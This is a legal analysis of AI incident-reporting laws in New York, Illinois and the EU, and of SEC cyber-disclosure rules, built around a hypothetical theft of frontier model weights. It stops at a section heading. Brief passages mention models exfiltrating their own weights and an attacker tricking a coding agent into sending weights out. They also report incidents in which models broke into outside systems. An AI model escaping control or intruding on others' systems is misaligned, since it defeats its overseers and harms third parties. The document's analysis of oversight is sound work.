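The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, required large developers to report "safety incidents". These included the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorized access to them. Such an event counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a serious crime committed by an AI model without meaningful human intervention.

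The list of events and the idea of increased risk closely follow SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Reports went to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

Since unauthorized access was on the list, the developer in the test case would not have needed to know whether the intruder copied anything. It would have had to decide whether the access was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, which depends partly on the model. Suppose the developer's safety tests had found that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that only its refusals prevented this. An unknown intruder in the weight store, with nine days of traffic logs missing, would then be good evidence of increased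 risk, because a thief can remove the refusals. If the tests had found no dangerous abilities, the developer would have had a reasonable case for not reporting.

The developer could also have made a more technical argument. Under the December text, harm caused by "an intervening human actor", such as a thief, counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the thief's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. A developer with excellent security could have argued that nothing reasonable would have stopped a foreign intelligence service, so any deaths that followed would not be critical harm and the theft had not raised the risk of it. That would have given the developers with the best security the weakest duty to report a breach. A court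 might well have rejected the argument, since the legislature had put theft on the list, and a developer that had lost nine days of logs would have struggled to make it.

Those missing logs might also have been reportable on their own. The list included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", again only if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The table assumes the developer has spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, because the December version defined large developers by that spending rather than by revenue.

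| Day | What the developer has reason to believe | December 2025 version | Current New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone may be misusing an engineer's credentials | Probably no report yet | No report |
| 3 | An intruder reached the weight store | Report due by Day 6, if the access shows an increased risk of critical harm | No report |
| 20 | The intruder may well have copied the weights | Report due by Day 23, if the clock had not already started | No report |
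| 60 | The same as on Day 20 | Earlier duty unaffected | No report |

On Day 20, the government agency's warning, combined with the confirmed access and the missing logs, would have made silence very hard to defend under the December version. The developer could have objected that the agency's suspicion was only an opinion, but it had still learned that the agency had given the warning, and a reasonable person would take that seriously.

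### How New York adopted the injury condition

The New York legislature passed the original bill on June 12, 2025. A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can agree to sign it if lawmakers promise to amend it soon afterwards, a procedure called a chapter amendment. Berman and Oberfield note that Governor Hochul has used this procedure actively. The December text was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, but by then she and the legislature had already agreed to replace it.

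According to City & State, Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. She treated it as her best offer, and the talks stalled for a while. Her approval message objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield also attribute her position to pressure from technology companies.

Hochul's proposal gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only when one had definitely taken place. The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, got the 72-hour deadline restored in the final agreement, along with the requirement to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The agreement also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires only a description of how they approach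 them. It dropped the spending-based definition of a large developer and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

City & State counts the reporting rule among the sponsors' successes, and they did secure a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. But the definition of an incident came from California, including its injury condition, and for stolen weights that mattered more than the shorter deadline. The sponsors kept the requirement that developers report before they are sure an incident has occurred, but a developer whose weights are stolen will seldom have reason to suspect that the theft has caused an injury.

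The legislature made the agreed changes in the March 2026 amendment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed all of the December text, replaced it with a new article and moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. Descriptions of the old version are still easy to find. For instance, the summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) gives the threshold of 100 people and the $30 million penalty. A reader who relied on it would conclude that New York requires developers to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

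### DIGIT and the attorney general

The Department of Financial Services has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, to receive the reports and administer the law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September 2026. On November 10 the office opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

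Registration could give DIGIT a way to ask a large developer about a theft it heard of elsewhere. Each large developer has to name three contacts, and the first is responsible for receiving the office's inquiries about the law. But the article doesn't explicitly require the company to answer those inquiries. A large developer that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

DIGIT's power to adopt rules implementing the law may matter more. It could use that power to define "reasonable belief" or settle which of the two starting points governs. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Under that provision, DIGIT might require a report of any confirmed intrusion into a weight store, as a category separate from critical safety incidents.

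Such a rule would have some support in the text. The examples of additional requirements are expressly not a complete list, and the legislature found timely reporting essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A developer challenging the rule would point out that the legislature had repealed a text covering exactly this kind of intrusion, and would argue that an agency should not bring it back by regulation. It could add that permission to "consider" a requirement is not clearly permission to impose one. The challenge would be serious. A rule that only clarified "reasonable belief" would be much safer in court, but it would leave the injury condition in place and so not change the result in the test case.

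The attorney general enforces the reporting duty through civil suits. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones can face the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. A developer that is sued may argue that someone else, such as the thief, was responsible for the injury. That argument might reduce the developer's blame for the injury, but it would not explain its failure to report.

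A developer can also be penalized for breaking its own published safety framework, as in California. New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail" might make their frameworks more specific about how they protect weights and keep logs, which would make violations easier to prove.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed, or operating at least partly in New York. This clearly includes a chatbot available nationwide, but it may not include an unreleased model that a company has trained and used only in California, even though the theft of that model could be more dangerous than the theft of one already on the market.

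An intrusion in December 2026 would come before the law takes effect, but if it injured someone in 2027, the developer might still have to report it, because the incident would not be complete until the injury. DIGIT could then pass the report to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share such reports confidentially through an existing platform for financial regulators. A report due in New York within three days could then reach California well before that state's own deadline.

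### Illinois's single clock

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the date as July 6, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives it as July 7. The Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same words as New York's current law.

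SB 315 has a simpler deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The text doesn't mention a determination, so a company in Illinois can't argue that it was entitled to wait until its inquiry reached a conclusion. In the poisoning example, the report would be due by Day 208, with no dispute over which starting point applies.

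In Illinois, the report goes to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In New York, DIGIT receives it first and decides whether to forward it to the attorney general. Both states have the same maximum penalties, which apply only to large developers, and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The 24 hours begin when the developer "discovers" the danger.

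Illinois requires no report on any of the four days of the test case, for the same reason as New York. The act encourages developers to voluntarily report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but it doesn't do the same for suspected incidents involving frontier models. It also lacks a general rulemaking section like New York's, so the emergency agency would find it harder to add a duty to report intrusions.

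### Whether an audit would reveal a suspicion

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which deals with the safety framework and public transparency. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer has reported everything it should.

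An auditor could still come across a suspected theft. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, which must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized transfer. An auditor checking compliance would reasonably ask for records of intrusions into the weight store, and the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. If the framework commits the developer to keeping complete traffic logs, nine missing days might be a material deviation that the auditor has to describe and explain. "Unreleased" more naturally refers to weights the developer has not published, even if customers can use the model over the internet, though a developer might object that a model already on sale is not "unreleased".

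Section 10 also contains the same ban on misleading statements as California's law, so if the developer had announced that it had "no evidence" of theft, the auditor might have to compare that statement with the internal investigation. This check would not apply to a developer that had made no announcement.

The public may not see the auditor's full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish the report and send a copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general, but it may first remove passages to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security. An account of how an intruder reached the weights would be an obvious thing to remove. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there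 too.

The audit would also be slow. If the intrusion happened in February 2028 and the auditor delivered its report in December, the published version could appear as late as January 2029, long after the developer had closed its inquiry on Day 60. The audits might not cover an intrusion in 2027 at all, because the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028 and the first auditor may have no reason to examine the year before.

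An employee could act sooner. Illinois's whistleblower protection closely resembles California's, and covered employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. As in California, it is unclear whether the law protects someone who knows only of an unreported theft that has injured nobody. New York's article has no whistleblower section, so an employee there would need protection from another law.

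## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines by the harm they lead to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists weight exfiltration among the events that signatories agree to report within five days. Article 73 covers incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and rarely applies to weight theft.

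A theft that has harmed nobody probably isn't a serious incident under the Act, but it probably is reportable under the Code. Confirmed access to the weights is enough, even if nobody can show that they were copied. In the test case, a developer that has signed the Code would therefore have to file a first report by Day 8, while one that hasn't signed would probably not have to file one.

### The Act's list of harms

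Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules. In a statement published with the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they mention estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

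These providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no number of days and asks only that they report "without undue delay". A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

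- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list of harms is longer than California's. If thieves used a stolen model to wreck a factory's machinery, the attack would probably count even if nobody got hurt. But an incident must still involve a listed harm, so a developer that suspects a theft has to consider whether the theft itself could be one.

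Harm to property is the category most likely to cover weight theft. Weights can cost more than $100 million to produce, and much of their value depends on nobody else having them. But a developer whose weights are stolen still has an undamaged copy. California's statute expressly includes intangible property. The AI Act does not define "property", and the word's place beside "the environment" suggests physical damage. A court could decide either way, but if the loss of a trade secret were enough, many ordinary corporate leaks could also count as AI incidents.

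The other candidate is fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. The theft might qualify if an intruder could extract people's private details from the weights and the developer had broken data protection law by failing to secure them. But it is hard to establish what the weights contain, and few developers would volunteer this argument, since they would be reporting their own violation.

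Both arguments also face a problem with the opening words of the definition, because a break-in at a storage server is not obviously an incident "of an AI system". Recital 115 of the Act's explanatory preamble, which Springlex (2024) prints alongside Article 55, describes the duty as applying when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Stealing a model is neither developing it nor using it. The thief may use it later, so an attack with the stolen copy could be a serious incident even though the theft was not.

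Article 55 separately requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A theft may be evidence that a provider failed to do so, but the article does not require providers to report such failures.

### Exfiltration in the Code

Measure 9.3, under Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signatories have five days to report if their model's involvement led, "directly or indirectly", to a serious breach of cybersecurity, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" and cyberattacks. The same deadline applies whether they have established that causal link or only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it exists. The five days start when they "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident".

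None of this wording mentions an injury. Measure 9.3 has four groups of events. Three repeat the harms in Article 3(49), and the fourth, cybersecurity breaches, has no counterpart in the Act.

The chapter's glossary helps a regulator in two ways. First, it defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, whether by the model "and/or an unauthorised actor". As in SB 53, a developer that has confirmed access therefore doesn't need to know whether the intruder copied anything. Second, under the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is the minimum that a term covers. A signatory would struggle to argue that an exfiltration was too small to be a "serious" breach, because the term covers exfiltration.

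The glossary also contains the best argument for not reporting. Where the Act defines a term, its definition prevails, and the Act defines "serious incident". A signatory could argue that Commitment 9 concerns only serious incidents, and that Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition. The five-day rule would then apply only to breaches that lead to a listed harm. It would still have some effect, because a signatory whose model was involved in a fatal cyberattack would have to report within 5 days instead of 10. A theft that led to no listed harm would be a "near miss", the Code's term for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories mention near misses only as background when they report something else.

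But the five-day rule mentions exfiltration without mentioning its consequences, so it probably isn't limited to exfiltration that kills people. The signatories also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and an appendix lists a model's vulnerability to theft as a source of such risks. The broader reading is therefore a better account of what the signatories promised. It is less certain that the Commission can punish a company for breaking that promise, because a voluntary code can't expand the Act's definition.

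### Whether the model led to the breach

A developer could also object that its model did not cause the breach. The report is due when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, and in the test case an intruder with stolen credentials caused it, with the weights as the target.

Other parts of the Code fit this objection. The same clause covers cyberattacks, in which someone uses a model as a tool, and escapes, in which the model copies its own weights. Signatories' final reports must also include a root cause analysis that describes the model outputs that led to the incident, but copying a file from a server involves no model outputs. On this reading, the rule is about what models do, so a theft by a human would count only if the thief got the model to help, for instance by tricking a coding agent with access to the stored weights into sending out the files.

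The main reply is that the glossary expressly includes exfiltration by an "unauthorised actor". The objector can read these words as covering only a thief who tricks the agent, but "and/or" means that the actor can also do it alone, and the drafters surely had in mind the ordinary case of someone who breaks into a server and copies the weights. "Directly or indirectly" also allows a loose connection. The reporting period runs from awareness of the model's "involvement", a word that fits a stolen model better than causation does. If the purpose is to control systemic risk, a dangerous model in the hands of a hostile government matters just as much whether a person stole it or it exfiltrated itself.

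The drafters seem to have written one introductory sentence about causation for all four groups of events, and it fits theft badly. An explicit definition should normally count for more than an awkward introductory sentence, so a cautious signatory would report. A company that did not report would still have a respectable argument that it was not required to.

### What a signatory has to suspect

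In the Code, "suspect with reasonable likelihood" applies to the causal relationship between the model and a breach that is presumed to have occurred. New York's similar-sounding "reasonable belief" requires the developer to have grounds to believe that an incident has occurred at all.

That wording works well for a cyberattack. Suppose criminals break into a hospital's network using malware that appears to have been written by a signatory's model. The breach is certain, but the signatory only suspects that its model was involved, and it must report without waiting for proof.

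A developer that suspects weight theft doesn't know whether anyone took the weights, but if someone did, the model's involvement is obvious. Read literally, the Code does not require the developer to report on that kind of suspicion alone.

This matters less than it might, because access counts as exfiltration. By Day 3 of the test case, the developer has confirmed that an intruder got into the weight store, so it has an actual breach to report even if it doesn't know whether the weights were copied. The literal reading excludes the suspicious login on Day 0, and it would also exclude a tip that the developer cannot connect to any intrusion. If a government agency warned a signatory that a foreign service had its weights, and the signatory found no trace of a break-in in its systems, it could say that it had only a suspected breach.

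A regulator might answer that anyone who suspects a theft of weights also suspects that the model was involved in it, so the suspicion covers both. The agreement to interpret the Code by its purpose supports this argument, which is fair but relies on a strained reading of the sentence.

Signatories could make the same argument about encrypted files here as under SB 53, since they have committed to encrypting unreleased weights in storage as appropriate. But an engineer who works with the model would probably have had permission to decrypt the weights.

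### When a provider becomes aware

Neither the Act nor the Code defines "become aware" or specifies whose knowledge counts, so the phrase is as open to dispute as "discovering" in SB 53.

The Code makes deliberate ignorance harder than New York's law does. Signatories commit to keeping track of relevant information, which includes reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also commit to investigating the causes and effects of serious incidents. A signatory that stopped looking into a break-in to avoid becoming aware of anything would break those commitments. One of the chapter's introductory recitals says that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, and gives this as a reason for keeping records beforehand. The nine days of missing traffic logs are an example of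 such information.

The Code's awareness test is hard to reconcile with its suspicion test. Article 73, from which the Code seems to have taken its wording, keeps the two separate. A provider of a high-risk system must report immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Under the Code, a suspicion can be enough to require a report, but the deadline does not start to run until the signatory is aware of its model's involvement. If awareness meant certainty, a signatory with a strong suspicion would have a duty to report but no deadline. It makes more sense to treat a signatory as aware once it knows the facts that make its model's involvement reasonably likely. In the test case, that happens on Day 3.

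### Deadlines and follow-up reports

The Code's deadlines closely follow those in Article 73, with one addition.

| Event | First report under the Code | Report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
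| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

All of these are maximum periods. Article 73 requires providers to report immediately once they have established the link, and within two days at most for a "widespread infringement", a violation that affects people in several member states. The Code allows signatories to miss its deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase it doesn't define. If a break-in by a foreign intelligence service counted as exceptional, as the company might think it should, signatories could miss the deadlines for reporting the most serious thefts.

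Missing evidence is a poor reason to delay a report, since signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", may approximate dates, and record what they don't yet know. The signatories also recognized in the Code that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has made the same point about its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates that template to November 4, 2025.

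The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, even if it hasn't established what happened.

This rule is sensible for a suspected theft because the developer may never learn whether the weights were copied. It could replace its credentials, repair its logging, and work out what a hostile group could do with a copy of the model, then file a final report stating that copying remains possible. If it closed its investigation without taking these steps, the incident would stay unresolved and the developer would have to keep sending updates every four weeks. Signatories also keep their documentation for at least five years, so the AI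 Office could return to the case if a copy appeared later.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where the incidents happened. This category covers systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and certain AI in regulated products. Model weights on a storage server are not such a system. A model can be part of one, but copying its weights doesn't change how the system works for its users.

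Article 73 also uses the same definition of a serious incident, so a theft would again have to lead to a listed harm. That harm would have to come from the high-risk system, but a thief normally runs a private copy elsewhere. Latham & Watkins explain that the Commission's draft guidance would limit Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights where companies already have equivalent reporting duties, as in critical infrastructure under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive.

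Tampering is the main exception. Suppose an intruder alters the weights behind software that decides which emergency patients see a doctor first, and a patient dies after the software ranks them too low. The provider would have to report the death as soon as it suspected a link to the software, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident.

For now, even that example is mostly theoretical. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it has little to govern until the classification rules apply.

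The Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. A company that develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it will, with some exceptions, report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this part of a wider move to centralize enforcement. These changes don't affect the reporting of weight theft. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definition of a serious incident, the reporting duty in Article 55 or the deadlines in Article 73.

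The Commission's guidance has not settled the matter either. The Act gave the Commission until August 2, 2025 to explain Article 73. It published a draft that September, which an Italian banking-law site hosts as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), and took comments until November 7. The draft mentions the separate duty in Article 55 only to say that the guidance does not cover it, so developers of general-purpose models still cannot learn from it whether theft alone is a serious incident.

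### Who has signed

The European Commission lists about twenty signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains the incident rules. Commitment 9 matters only for signatories that have a model with systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025), but Meta still has to comply with the Act. TechInformed noted that no Chinese developers were among the early signatories.

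Article 55 binds Meta in the same way as OpenAI, but the two companies show compliance differently. A signatory may rely on the Code. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" and let the Commission assess them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same account.

A non-signatory therefore has no five-day deadline and has made no promise about exfiltration. The Commission could still compare its procedures with the Code. The comparison would be useful for judging timing, because if the largest developers can report a serious incident within a few days, a company that takes two months has probably delayed unduly. It would be much less useful for deciding whether theft counts as a serious incident, because other companies' promises don't add a harm to the definition in Article 3(49).

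Signatories benefit from the same limit. The Commission can fine a provider that infringes the Act, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, but breaking the Code is not itself a listed ground for a fine. If a theft without victims falls outside the Act's definition, a signatory that conceals it may have broken only its commitment under the Code. The Commission could then refuse to accept the company's signature as evidence of compliance and ask for other proof, which would be embarrassing and expensive for the company.

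### Enforcement since August 2026

The reporting duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and other information
- evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary
- ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

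Information requests may be the most useful of these powers for suspected theft. The Commission can request any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, including the duty to protect the model. It could ask a developer whether anyone had accessed its weights without permission. A developer that left out an intrusion could be fined for an incomplete answer, even if it had never been required to report the intrusion.

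The Commission would need a reason to ask. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, could provide one, since it can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An employee could also provide one. The Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements, but an employee who knows only about an unreported theft has the same difficulty as in California, because not reporting the theft may not be an infringement. The chairs of the safety chapter thought the existing legal protections were limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

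The Commission has begun to use its powers. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), they concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organizations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

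In both incidents a model attacked someone else, which is the situation the Code's language about causation fits best. Even so, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

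OpenAI's conduct shows how much is still up to the developer. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report the company filed although the Act may not have required it. But OpenAI filed no formal report about the "RubyGems" security incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. If a theft of weights is only suspected, however, the AI Office may have no source other than the developer.

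### The test case in the EU

The developer in the test case has signed the Code. The table compares its position with that of an identical company that hasn't. It assumes that the model has systemic risk and that the developer first put it on the EU market after August 2, 2025.

| Day | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0: suspicious login | No report yet | No report |
| 3: access confirmed, logs missing | Clock probably starts; first report due by Day 8 | Probably no report |
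| 20: agency suspects copying | First report already due; update due by Day 36 | Probably no report |
| 60: inquiry closes without a finding | Next update due by Day 64, unless the developer has resolved the incident | Probably no report |

The update dates assume that the signatory files its first report on Day 8. If it has taken all necessary corrective measures by Day 60, it can close the case with a final report by Day 120, even if it still doesn't know whether anyone copied the weights.

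A signatory that wanted to delay reporting could claim that it wasn't sure the intruder had reached readable weights until the agency's message on Day 20, which would move the first report to Day 25. If it argued instead that a theft by humans is not something its model "led to", it would file no report.

The assumption about the date matters because providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 55 doesn't yet cover a model it has never released. The Code adds the most to the Act for these unreleased models, because its signatories promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development.

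The two companies' positions become more similar once there is a victim. In the poisoning example, the police arrest a suspect on Day 200, and by Day 205 the developer's investigators think the suspect probably used a stolen copy. If the victim was in the EU and suffered serious harm, the incident meets the Act's definition as long as the model contributed to it. The Code counts use by "other actors", which would include a thief, as use of the model.

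Here the Code's suspicion test works as its drafters intended, because the injury is certain and only the model's role in it is in doubt. The signatory would have to report the injury by Day 220, or by Day 215 if the victim had died. If it hadn't already reported the theft, the five-day rule would bring the deadline forward to Day 210. The non-signatory would have to report "without undue delay", but Article 55 doesn't mention suspicion, and the company could say it was still trying to establish whether the copy was its own.

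## US securities rules on disclosing cyber incidents

Reports under the California, New York, Illinois and EU laws go to government offices. US securities law can instead require a developer whose shares trade in the United States to tell the public about an intrusion. The rule is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form public companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

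Item 1.05 does not require death, injury or proof of copying. By Day 3 of the test case, the developer has an incident to assess. Whether it must file depends largely on how much of its value rests on the weights, so a company that only does AI may have to disclose an intrusion that a much larger company could leave undisclosed.

### What counts as an incident

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in July 2023. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems or the information in them. An intruder who gets into a weight store puts the confidentiality of the weights at risk whether or not they copy anything, so the developer doesn't need its missing logs to know that it has had an incident. The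 argument about encrypted files, which might help a developer under SB 53, is weaker here because the definition also covers the systems themselves.

The definition includes systems that a company uses but does not own, so a break-in at a rented data center can be an incident for the developer as well as the data center's owner. OpenAI is a private company, but if an intruder reached its weights on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft would have to assess whether the intrusion was material to its own shareholders.

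According to the SEC's final rule (2023), the original proposal would have required companies to disclose whether anyone had stolen, altered or accessed data, and some commenters wanted them to disclose lost intellectual property as well. The final version requires only the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and of its impact or reasonably likely impact. A developer therefore doesn't have to state separately whether the weights were stolen. But if the possible loss of the weights is what makes the incident material, a description of its scope that omitted that possibility would be hard to defend.

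### The decision that starts the clock

The four business days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. As with the determination tests described earlier, this gives the company some control over the deadline. The SEC foresaw that companies might put off the decision, so the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

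The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing the meeting of the board committee that must decide whether an incident is material, and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. The SEC did not provide an extension for investigations that are still open. It also said that when an incident affects a company's "crown jewels", the company may know enough to decide before it has complete information. The weights of a frontier model seem to be a clear example of crown jewels.

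The first filing can be incomplete, in which case the company notes what it has not yet determined and amends the filing later. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the company must determine the missing information without unreasonable delay and file the amendment within four business days after it does so or after the information becomes available. If nobody ever finds out whether the intruder copied the weights, the company does not have to amend the filing on that point.

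A company that misses the deadline breaks the reporting rules, and the SEC can sue it. But a missed Item 1.05 filing does not by itself count as fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, at least until the company's next quarterly or annual report is due. The company's statements in the meantime carry more legal risk than the missed filing.

### Probability and magnitude

The SEC applies the Supreme Court's existing test of materiality to cyber incidents. The test began with *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a deal. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would think it important to their decision, or if it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The SEC adds that companies should resolve doubts in favor of investors.

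In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing the probability that it will occur and its anticipated magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and argued that they had been too tentative to be material. A merger can transform a small company, so investors may care about one even when it is still unlikely.

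A possible weight theft doesn't quite fit this description, because *Basic* refers to events that "will occur", and by Day 3 of the test case the intruder has either already copied the weights or not. A company could argue that the weighing applies only to future events, and that it has nothing to weigh until it finds that copying occurred.

That argument is weak. Someone who buys the developer's shares on Day 10 bears the same risk whether there is a 20% chance that the theft has already happened or a 20% chance that it will happen. Most of the damage would also come later, for instance if a rival used the weights to undercut the developer's prices, and such events are contingent in exactly the sense used in *Basic*.

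*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the third case on which the SEC relies, gives more direct support. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, and doctors had told it that some users had lost their sense of smell. The Court unanimously rejected the company's argument that these reports could not be material unless they were statistically significant. It was uncertain whether the product had already injured people, so inconclusive evidence about a past event can be material.

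The method is harder to apply to a theft than to a merger. Merger talks leave signs that lawyers can count, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. A careful spy leaves few, so one expert might put the chance of copying at 5% and another at 50%. A theft is also a past event that the company can investigate, so it has good reason to spend a few days looking before it estimates that chance, but much less reason to wait once the remaining evidence is gone.

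### A 20% chance of losing $10 billion

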